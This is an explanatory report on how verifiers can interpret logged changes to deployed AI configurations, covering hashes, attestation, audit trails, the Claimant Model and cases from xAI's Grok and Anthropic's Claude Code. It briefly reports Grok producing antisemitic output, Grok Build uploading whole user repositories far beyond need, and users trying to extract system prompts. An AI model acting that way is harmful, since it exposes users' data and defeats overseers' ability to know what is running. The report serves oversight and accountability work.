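# Interpreting logged changes to AI deployment configurations: what a verifier can conclude

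## What a configuration log records and who reads it

A configuration log is an append-only, public or semi-public record of changes to a deployed AI system. The company that serves the system, called the provider, adds one signed entry for each change, and nobody can alter an old entry without leaving a trace. Each entry describes the diff, or difference, between the configurations before and after the change.

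A provider tests a model, publishes the results and sells access under a name such as GPT-5.2 Thinking, then keeps adjusting the system behind that name for months. A hospital that chose the product because of the published tests cannot easily tell whether they still describe what it is using. A dated record of every change would help if its readers can understand the entries. A changed number or a new string of characters is much harder to interpret than an edited instruction in plain English, which anyone can follow.

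### The layers of a deployed system

A chatbot or an API (the interface that lets one firm's software send requests to another's) connects users to a system of several parts. The provider can change any of them without changing the product's name. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) observes that public discussion still treats "the model" as the thing that answers, refuses or makes mistakes.

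The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A provider can swap one set for another behind an alias, a name that points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers lists four updates between late June and late November 2026 to the model behind the alias chat-latest. Such swaps can have unintended effects. In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week. OpenAI had wanted to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

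The system prompt is the provider's standing instructions, written in ordinary language, which the model receives before the user's messages. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a system prompt update intended to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The notice does not include the text of the update.

Safety classifiers are separate models that score requests or answers for harm. The provider picks a threshold, and the classifier blocks or reroutes anything that scores at or above it. Moving the threshold changes what users can get from the system without changing the main model or the classifier. Providers seldom mention their thresholds. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told developers that a monitor would check agents' work and might stop a conversation for review, but it did not say how suspicious the work had to look before the monitor would do so.

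Routing decides which model handles each request. In October 2025 OpenAI said that conversations showing signs of acute distress could go to a model the user had not selected. A routing rule can also change what a system refuses. Schmalbach cites OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers and can send a request to a second model when the first declines it on content-moderation grounds.

Default settings include reasoning effort, which is roughly how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also accidentally shortened the Extended setting, which is meant for people who want more thinking, and fixed this on 4 February. For 25 days, customers who chose Extended got less reasoning than before, although the model's name stayed the same.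 The note explaining these changes is also dated 4 February.

The last item is the serving build, the compiled software that runs the model and returns its answers. A fault in this software can look to users as if the model has become less capable. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI did not specify in the entry which component was at fault. It had released both models three days earlier and did not change their names after the fix.

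Most governance rules apply to a model's weights, but many changes happen in the layers around them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes this mismatch in a survey of provider disclosure.

### Hashes, signatures, logs, attestation and builds

Five technical terms recur in any discussion of these records.

A hash is a short value that anyone can compute from a file with a public formula. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Someone who has the file can therefore check that it is the one that was logged, but the hash doesn't show what the file does or how much it differs from the previous version.

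A digital signature is created with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that no one has edited it since, but the signature does not show whether the text is true.

An append-only log accepts new entries only at the end and makes any later edit or deletion detectable. In a simple version, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Stronger versions add witnesses, independent organisations that co-sign the log's state so that its operator cannot quietly rewrite the whole chain or show different histories to different readers.

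An attestation is a signed statement of what software a machine loaded or what test somebody ran. In a hardware attestation, the processor hashes each piece of software as the machine starts up and signs the result. A remote user can compare those hashes with the published ones before sending any data. The purpose is to let a remote party decide whether to trust the machine, according to *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard from Google.

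Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the compiled files bit for bit. An outsider can then connect a hash in a log to human-readable source code. The outsider cannot do this if the provider keeps the code secret or the build produces slightly different files each time.

### Three kinds of verifier

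In this report, a verifier is anyone who checks log entries, though Laurie and colleagues, like other writers on attestation, use the word for a component that automatically checks a machine's evidence. *Transparency Logs*, a guide from transparency.dev, which maintains open-source tools for such logs, distinguishes two kinds of checking. The first is confirming that the log works properly, meaning that the entry is there, earlier entries haven't been changed or removed, and everyone sees the same list. Software does this well. The second is judging whether an entry's content is acceptable, which requires the verifier to have the relevant knowledge.

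Who has that knowledge varies from log to log. Browsers rely on certificates to recognise genuine websites, and a public log records the certificates that authorities issue, but only the owner of a web address can tell whether an authority issued a certificate for it without permission. The log for the Go programming language is easier to check because it lists a hash for every version of every software module, and anyone can confirm that no version has two different hashes. A configuration log is mostly like the certificate log, since the provider knows a great deal about each change that the entry may leave out. Verifiers can usefully be sorted by how much of this information they can see.

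A public reader, such as a journalist, customer or academic, has only the log entry. They can check its signature and date, read what the provider chose to write, and try the product themselves.

The auditor works under a confidentiality agreement and sees the entry together with sealed material, such as the full system prompt, the classifier's test questions or the source code of the serving build. If the public entry contains a hash of a sealed document, the auditor can confirm that the provider has handed over the same document it committed to on the day of the entry. Other readers get only the auditor's conclusion. In a neighbouring field, Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the provisioning of its private AI servers for the year to the end of April 2026, and the public can read the accountants' opinion (Apple, 2026).

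A regulator can see what the auditor sees and can also require the provider to explain why it chose one number over another, order a test that nobody ran, or call for the internal messages in which staff argued about the change. If the sealed file contains no test results, the auditor can report that they are missing, and the regulator can insist that the provider produce some.

### Three example entries

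A hypothetical provider's assistant keeps the same name throughout one spring. During that time, its configuration log gains three entries, each dated and validly signed.

| Entry | Layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | System prompt | (no such sentence) | "If the user asks about medication doses, advise them to check with a pharmacist." |
| B | Safety classifier | Refusal threshold 0.50 | Refusal threshold 0.65 |
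| C | Serving build | Hash 7c1e…a94f | Hash e05b…32d8 |

A lay reader of Entry A would guess that the assistant now adds a line about pharmacists when someone asks how much ibuprofen to take, and otherwise answers as before.

Entry B records a rise in the "refusal threshold" from 0.50 to 0.65, which a reader may well take to mean that the assistant refuses more. But someone who knows that the classifier blocks only what scores at or above the threshold will conclude that it blocks less, and may take the change for a loosening of about 15 per cent.

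Most people would ignore entry C, assuming it is routine maintenance that doesn't affect the answers. A more anxious reader might notice that the two hashes look unrelated and suspect that the provider has replaced the whole program.

### What exists today

As of December 2026, no AI provider appears to run a full configuration log, one that covers every layer with signed entries that nobody can change without detection. Several companies run parts of such a log.

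Some AI companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic keeps a dated history of the prompts for its Claude apps, but not for its API, in *System Prompts*. xAI posts the prompts for its Grok assistant on GitHub, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found no similar disclosure by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish the prompts of its chat products, which seems to conflict with the existence of xAI's repository. The repository has had gaps, however. In July 2025 xAI partly blamed a sentence in the system prompt for a series of antisemitic outputs from Grok, but Willison pointed out that the sentence was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand.

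Changelogs cover more layers in less detail. OpenAI's developer changelog and ChatGPT release notes, the source of most of the examples above, are ordinary web pages written in prose, without signatures or hashes for their entries. The company decides which changes to mention, and customers cannot fill the gaps from the answers they receive. Schmalbach compared the documentation of eight platforms and serving systems in April 2026 and found that none supplied a complete record of how it had handled an individual request. He proposes attaching a "route receipt" to each answer. This would complement a log of changes by showing which configuration a particular user received.

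The systems most similar to a configuration log come from companies that sell privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) commits the company to publishing, in an append-only log, hashes of all the code run by the servers behind its AI features. Apple's devices send data only to servers that attest to running software in that log. In 2026 the company extended the scheme to machines in Google's data centres and added an append-only ledger of the hardware, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains. Tinfoil, a smaller firm that hosts models for other businesses, describes a similar scheme in its *Attestation Architecture*. Tinfoil fixes the hashes of the firmware, the machine image and the model weights in a public configuration file, and the measurements that a correct machine should report go into a public log. The scheme also covers the table that assigns each model to its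 software, because Tinfoil compiles it into the router. A customer of either company could establish that entry C was genuine, but would still have to find out for themselves whether the new software answers differently, since both schemes record which files ran and don't describe behaviour.

### An audit-trail design for language models

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a registry that stores a hash of every approved system prompt. Each time an AI agent starts a task, the registry compares the stored hash with that of the running prompt. A mismatch suspends the agent until somebody has reviewed the change.

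*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a broader scheme. It gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which model version was live that day, with which prompt and settings, and who had approved it. In most organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment records and email.

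In this design, software at each stage of a model's life writes structured events to one append-only trail. A ServingConfigChanged event records the settings that shape behaviour in production, including the prompt template's identifier, the options for document search and tool use, and any feature switches. People also write entries. An Approval event records who made a decision, their reasons, its scope and the supporting documents, while a RiskWaiver event records permission to depart from a standard control. Each event includes the hash of the previous event. A small open-source program by the same researchers writes such a trail to a file and, on request, recomputes the hash chain and reports the first event that doesn't match.

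Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for readers without full access. A company publishes the address of an entry in its private store with a few harmless fields, such as version names and file hashes. An outside auditor can then confirm, without reading the private record, that it exists and fits the rest of the trail.

The researchers acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but cannot show that one caused another, so the bank's investigators would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. Their program demonstrates that such records require few resources to produce. The researchers leave it to future studies to determine whether auditors and regulators can use them.

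The format also lets whoever fills it in decide much of what to record. Every event has a details field, but the demonstration program does not restrict its content, and extra requirements depend on "profiles" that regulators or industries would have to write. The one example profile for high-risk systems requires an approval before deployment but does not cover later changes to settings. Under the basic format, entry B could contain only a timestamp, a few identifiers and the two numbers, and it would still pass every integrity check.

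## What a log entry proves on its own

A signed entry in an append-only log is strong evidence about the record and weak evidence about the AI system. A reader of entry C can be certain that the provider logged a new hash for its serving build and still not know whether the assistant answers differently. Five conclusions, each harder to establish than the last, lead from the record to the system:

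1. The provider committed to this record by this date.
2. Every reader sees the same record.
3. A given file matches the record.
4. That file is what is running.
5. The running system behaves in a stated way.

A bare entry, meaning one with nothing attached to it, supports conclusions 1 and 2 at most.

### From the record to the system

To show that a provider committed to a record by a certain date, a reader needs the provider's signature and a date that the provider could not have made up. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for logs of signed statements about software, and compares registering a statement to notarisation. The log service checks who signed, applies any admission rules it has published, adds the statement and issues a receipt. It need not read the statement,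 which the signer may encrypt, so a provider can log something false. Birkholz and colleagues accept this because their aim is to stop signers from disowning or hiding a statement later. The date shows when the entry joined the log, but the change itself may be weeks older, as it was with OpenAI's shortened thinking times.

To know that everyone sees the same record, a reader needs the log's checkpoint, a signed summary of its entries, from somebody outside the operator's control. Without that, an entry is not tamper-evident, according to Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a set of design notes for Google's open-source log software. If a provider runs its own log without outside witnesses, readers have to trust the provider. Even with witnesses, the log may be incomplete, because a change the provider never logged leaves no visible gap.

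A verifier needs the file itself to match it to the record. However, Birkholz and colleagues allow a signer to log only a hash when the content is too large or too sensitive to share, and a serving build is likely to be both. Public readers therefore can't check the file against entry C, though an auditor who has the sealed file can.

A matching file may still be unused in an archive. To show that the file is in use, a reader needs attestation from the machine that answers the requests. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployment that does this for a model's files. Its developers stored the expected hashes in a software image that the hardware attests. When a server starts, a loader program hashes the weights, configuration and tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model reads) and lets the model start only if all the hashes match.

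Attestation covers only what its designers include. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists what it would have to cover for a language model: the weights, the serving code, the settings that control how the system picks each word, the time, and any rules for steering the model's internal activity or filtering its output. If the attested program reads its refusal threshold from a database as it runs, a provider could move the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 without changing any attested hash. A configuration may also be running in only part of a deployment. Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to show whether it was live in a small pilot, a partial rollout or everywhere. Ordinary customers get none of this information. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that public documentation and standard API access were generally not enough to check that the model a company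 had evaluated was the one it was serving.

Knowing exactly which files are running doesn't tell anyone how the system behaves. Someone has to test the configuration in use. For example, tests in April 2025 found that xAI's Grok no longer named Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the system prompt had not changed. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training or adjusted output probabilities. A log of system prompts would have contained no entry for that change. Customers can always test behaviour, even without a log, but testing alone shows only that the answers have changed, not which change was responsible.

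### The Claimant Model

Trillian's engineers found that people designing new logs tended to copy the design of the log for website certificates, including parts that did not suit the new logs. The engineers wrote the Claimant Model to make designers first decide what a log is for.

In the model, a Claimant makes a Claim, an assertion that could be false. The Claimant signs a Statement, the data from which a reader can reconstruct the Claim. A Believer relies on the Claim to do something they would not do if it were false. A Verifier can find out whether the Claim is false and reports any false Claim to an Arbiter, who can act on the report. In a configuration log, the provider is the Claimant and the log entry is the Statement. The Believer might be a hospital that keeps using the assistant after an update, with an auditor as Verifier and a regulator as Arbiter.

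The Believer usually can't check the Claim, so the model makes the Verifier a separate role. A Believer who doesn't much trust the Claimant can wait for verification before acting. One with more trust can act at once and rely on a Verifier to catch false Claims later. A hospital can hardly stop using its assistant every time the provider edits a setting, so it will mostly act before verification. This works only if every Claim the hospital relies on eventually reaches a Verifier. According to Trillian, ensuring this is the main purpose of a log. A false Claim need not be a lie. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists causes including software bugs, human error, rogue employees, coercion, stolen signing keys and greed.

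Under the Claimant Model, the Claimant must sign the Statement, the Claim must be falsifiable, and a reader must be able to derive the Claim from the Statement alone. The third requirement is hard to meet. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* gives the example of a fictional phone maker, PhoneCo, which logs a version number and a hash for each software update. The guide derives three claims from that entry: the update has this hash, no other update has this version number, and the software works correctly and has no known attacks. Only PhoneCo can confirm that a hash belongs to a genuine release. Anyone can look for duplicate version numbers, and a security company can search the update for malware.

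In the working notes for Sigsum, another transparency log, one developer doubted that the claim about correct software met the model's own rule (Sigsum, 2021). The doubt seems justified, because a version number and a hash contain no information about whether software works, so the reader has to get that part of the claim elsewhere. A provider could avoid the problem by writing the claim as a full sentence in every entry.

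### Entries A, B and C as claims

The hypothetical provider's three entries each yield a narrow claim.

| Entry | Claim | Who could show it false | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The system prompt now contains the sentence about pharmacists | An auditor who can see live prompts | Find a live prompt without the sentence |
| B | A refusal threshold that was 0.50 is now 0.65 | An auditor who can see the classifier's scores | Find a request that scored 0.60 and that the classifier still blocked |
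| C | The serving build now has the hash e05b…32d8 | A user whose software receives attestations, or an auditor with access to the servers | Find a server running a build with a different hash |

Members of the public can try to check entry A by asking the assistant to repeat its instructions, but the answer may not be reliable. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, passed on a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its prompt. He later added that the refusal might be a display fault, and that he could not tell whether a prompt extracted by another user was Heavy's own or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by a web search. Asking the assistant about ibuprofen doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. The lay reader took entry A to mean that the assistant now mentions pharmacists. That is a separate claim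 about behaviour, which anyone can test in a few minutes but which the provider never made.

Entry B lacks the required context. It does not identify the classifier, the kind of harm it detects, or whether it scores requests or answers. Without a definition of the threshold, a reader cannot tell whether a higher or lower value is stricter. Users see refusals but never scores, so the public could not prove the entry false. Even an auditor who found a refusal at 0.60 would have to check that the main model had not declined the request by itself.

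Entry C meets all three requirements if it is read only as a claim about a hash. For software that outsiders can rebuild, Sigsum's *Use-case specific claimant models* adds a second claim, that the file is the output of a reproducible build, which outsiders with the source code can try to disprove. Most customers care whether the new build gives the same answers as the old one, but entry C contains no claim about that. If the answers get worse, nobody can use the entry to show that the provider was wrong.

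### How far an entry should move belief

A log entry is useful to the extent that it should change a reader's belief about the question they care about. This depends on how much more likely the same entry would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. A claim can be true, signed and falsifiable without being useful in this way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of 10,000 changes are harmful. To identify them, the provider runs a test that flags 80 per cent of the harmful changes and 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

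| | Test flags it | Test passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless changes | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All changes | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

A new hash alone leaves the chance of harm at 2 per cent, because every new build gets a new hash, harmful or not. A pass in the entry lowers the chance to 40 in 9,350, or about 0.4 per cent, and a flag raises it to 160 in 650, or about 25 per cent.

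The same calculation works with odds:

*odds of harm after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the change is harmful ÷ chance of it if the change is harmless)*

The odds start at 2 to 98. A flag multiplies them by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and a pass multiplies them by about 0.21 (0.20 ÷ 0.95). The hash alone leaves them unchanged.

Three-quarters of the flagged changes in this example are harmless, even though the test is fairly good, because harmless changes are so much more common. The result depends heavily on the share of all changes that are harmful. A flag would raise the chance of harm to about 3 per cent if that share were 0.2 per cent, and to 64 per cent if it were 10 per cent. The reader also needs to know how often the test flags harmful changes and how often it flags harmless ones. A provider that writes "passed safety testing" without giving these rates may be describing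 a test that flags 5 per cent of both. A pass on that test would leave the chance of harm at 2 per cent, the same as with the hash alone.

A bare entry still has some value. If a hospital notices strange answers on a Tuesday, an entry dated Monday gives it somewhere to start looking. Customers who see that a build has changed also know when to rerun their own tests, and the provider can't later claim that it changed nothing that week.

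### xAI's published prompts

xAI's experience with Grok shows how a provider can publish its configuration and run something else. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI had left the prompt open for users to see. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and said the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. "The system is working as it should," he wrote, according to Fortune (2025).

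On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The Decoder reported that xAI promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. People checked the repository and found that xAI had just deleted an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could back them up. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* quoted an expert who doubted that this line was the cause. A few days later, in an account reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to code elsewhere in the system had restored a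 set of old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. xAI said it had removed instructions, tested the results, and identified three lines as the main causes, including a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

Willison could not find that line anywhere in the published history. The technology blogger Gruber (2025) noted that publishing prompts had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after the May incident. The repository looked the same whether or not the old instructions were live, so it was no more informative than a bare hash about what Grok was running. Outsiders learned of the gap only because xAI itself quoted the missing text.

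An append-only repository would not have helped, because the old instructions came back through the code and nobody needed to edit the published prompt. A check on the running system might have caught them. The registry that *Recursive Governance* proposes would have detected a mismatch if it hashed the running prompt after the software assembled it.

At first xAI's disclosure improved. On 15 July 2025 xAI described two further problems with Grok 4, including a tendency to search for Musk's opinions when asked for its own, and linked to the prompt edits meant to fix them. Willison (2025) could match a new line in the repository to each problem. The Future of Life Institute found that by November the repository covered several Grok products and the text that xAI adds to developers' requests.

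Then the updates seem to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, listed the last edit as six months old. That would explain why Willison wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major laboratory that published its chat prompts. xAI's safety framework, last updated in December 2025, describes system prompts as one of the company's safeguards but doesn't include them in the list of what the company may publish (xAI, 2025). xAI has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the code calls for a report on each model that includes the system prompt. Those reports go to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may be able to read prompts that the public cannot.

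In July 2026 a similar gap appeared in Grok Build, xAI's coding tool. Researchers found that it was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage. In one test it sent more than 5 gigabytes when the model needed 192 kilobytes. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, turned the uploads off and published the tool's source code. The 844,530 lines of published code still contain the upload function, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). A setting on xAI's servers keeps it switched off. Repeated tests found no further uploads, but in principle the company could turn them back on without updating the program on users' computers.

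## Reading a changed system prompt

A verifier can compare the old and new text of a system prompt to learn what the provider asked the model to do and, if the log's date is accurate, when those instructions took effect. The comparison does not show whether the model follows them.

Editing a prompt does not always change a model's answers as the developer intended. For *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects. They wanted to compare the old and new prompts by running them in the 101 projects whose developers had mentioned the change, but only seven had usable test cases or example inputs. The model's answers changed as intended in four of the seven, stayed the same in two despite edits such as adding worked examples, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate a rate,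 but nobody could have told these outcomes apart by reading the diffs.

### How far small edits move behaviour

Even an irrelevant change can affect a model's answers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same prompts and changed only the date in the system prompt, using every day of 2024. No date was reliably better than any other, but the gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on mathematics.

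Those gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, so they overstate the usual effect. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of accuracy across dates was 0.78 per cent of the average. Accuracy varied by the same amount across six wordings of the system prompt. A verifier should therefore expect a score to move by a percentage point or so after almost any edit, whatever its subject. *Dating the Model* mostly covers older open models, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that newer ones are still sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

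Long passages can also matter less than they appear to. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes two versions of an agent that turns questions into database queries. Removing the detailed instructions and examples from one version's prompt shortened it from 1,320 words to 530 and lowered the agent's score by 4 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The other version scored 88.4 per cent both with its full prompt and with about a third of it removed.

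The type of instruction may be a better guide to its effect on behaviour than its length. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which covers 17 models, persona and format instructions changed the models' internal processing deeply, while safety instructions hardly changed it. Deeper internal changes tended to come with larger effects on behaviour. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the biggest commercial systems. Entry A is also hard to classify, because its purpose is safety but it requires a specific addition to the answer.

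Predicting the effect of a particular edit is difficult even for strong models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and samples new answers to see whether the behaviour goes away. In one case, a system prompt rule to reply with "NO other text" caused a model to invent a file name. Without the rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone reading that rule would probably have expected it to affect only the format.

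Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. It was right about 73 per cent of the time when the edit mattered and 74 per cent when it didn't, compared with roughly 50 per cent for guessing. Tools that read the model's internal activity did not help. The questions were easier than those a log reader faces, because the researchers kept only edits with a large effect or almost none, and Opus could see the conversation. Anyone who can run the edited prompt can test its effect directly, and a full investigation cost $1 to $2.

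The evidence on people is weaker. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predict its personality. On average, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. But the researchers took the correct answers from the internal activity of a small model, not from what the chatbots said.

### A procedure for prompt diffs

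Neither people nor models can reliably predict the effect of an edit, so a verifier should use the diff to decide what to test. This takes six steps.

1. Compare the complete old and new texts, including deletions. Match identical passages first, so that a paragraph that has only moved doesn't look like one deletion and one addition.

2. Fill in the template variables and list everything the software adds at run time. A published prompt often has placeholders for the date, the user's location or the available tools. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, replaced such values with fixed markers before comparing prompts, so that a new date would not count as a new instruction. The verifier should still record the real values, since the date alone can move test scores.

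3. Look for other instructions that the new line might conflict with or reinforce. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 edits that introduced contradictions. In one of them, a prompt that already asked for chapters of "a meaningful length" gained the line "Keep it short!" Entry A could have a similar problem if the assistant's prompt also tells it to leave out disclaimers.

4. Note which models and products receive the line. The prompts that Anthropic publishes do not apply to its API, for example, so a hospital that uses the API should not expect an edit to them to change its answers.

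5. Write down the predicted effect before testing, in a form that could turn out wrong. For entry A it might be: "At least nine in ten answers about doses will mention a pharmacist, and answers will give the correct dose as often as before." The second half matters because it covers a side effect that the provider did not intend.

6. Remove the line, leave everything else alone and ask the same questions again. Engineers call this ablation. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises comparing the outcomes item by item. Each question needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Karvonen and colleagues used 30.

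A log of system prompts alone would miss changes to the tool descriptions sent with them. Paixão and colleagues studied five coding agents, which are programs that let a model read, edit and run code. They installed 1,886 releases and redirected each one to a local server that saved its first request to the model. In the latest release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the system prompt made up only 13 per cent of that request, while tool descriptions made up 77 per cent. One tool's description was longer than all the other instructions together. One release replaced 18 tool descriptions with a single search tool, and the next release restored them a day later.

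Paixão and colleagues also point out that developers can switch a model to a different prompt file by editing one line of code, without changing either file. The log should therefore record the assembled prompt that the model receives. Where the agent runs on the user's own computer, the public can check that prompt by intercepting the request in the same way. The public can't do this for a chatbot whose provider assembles the prompt on its own servers.

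Comparing answers from before and after an update is a poor substitute for the sixth step. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses two studies in which the same model ran under different system prompts. The participants had changed too, so differences in the model's behaviour could not be attributed to the prompt. Providers can also make several edits in quick succession. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that xAI did this within one week with its "Ask Grok" prompt.

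A public reader can't delete a line from a live product, but if the provider publishes the full prompt and sells the same model through an API, the reader can test the prompt there with and without the line. The result may differ from the app's behavior because the tools and filters are different. An auditor can ask the provider to run the test on the real configuration. In both cases, the result holds only for that surrounding prompt. For example, if two sentences make the same request, removing either one may change nothing.

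### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. Only one was to the system prompt, and none affected the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks. The company explained its reasons in a message inside the product, but users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change, which it now called "the wrong tradeoff".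 A log reader who saw the entry "default effort: high → medium" on 4 March could have inferred that anyone who had not chosen a setting would get faster and somewhat worse answers, but not how much worse they would be or how many people would mind.

The second change, on 26 March, would have misled a log reader. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper and quicker. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. Anthropic believes the bug also made customers reach their usage limits sooner.

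An honest entry written that day would have described the intended behaviour, so a reader would have expected a small loss of context after a long break. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but missed it when it ran on Opus 4.6.

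The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on 16 April, the day of its release, Anthropic added two limits: "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limits on 20 April.

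Someone reading the diff on 16 April would have predicted shorter messages. A careful reader might also have noticed that the limit on text between tool calls allowed no exceptions, unlike the limit on final responses. Coding agents often use that text to note what they have found and what they will do next, so this would have been a good reason to test code quality as well as message length. But nobody could have derived a 3 per cent drop from the wording, and Anthropic's own tests had missed it.

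Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say how many questions it contained, and a 3 per cent drop on a small test could be chance. Testing many lines on many evaluations also makes it more likely that one score will fall by chance. But two models showed the drop, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Anthropic added that the limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same sentence might be harmless in another prompt.

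The model list would have been useful in this entry. People who moved to Opus 4.7 on 16 April got a new model and a new prompt on the same day, so they could not have told which one caused a change. People who stayed on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 also got the length limits, but their model had not changed.

Without a log, users had to investigate the changes themselves. Each change affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it properly. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked the company to "at least tell users when the system prompt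 has changed". Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the reversal. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since the company may have removed the two limits and left other requests for brevity in place, but users would have needed a published prompt to check.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and had added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads, so that changes meant for one model would reach only that model. It also promised a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable, and said more of its staff would use the same version of Claude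 Code as the public. It opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions. These measures should help Anthropic catch bad changes, but they don't include publishing Claude Code's prompt.

### Reading the published Claude prompts

Changes to Claude's apps are easier to track because Anthropic keeps the old versions of their prompts. On the same day as the Claude Code limits, the prompt for the apps gained a milder request for focused and concise answers, as Willison noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). Someone who followed only the published prompts would have seen the milder request but not the strict limits.

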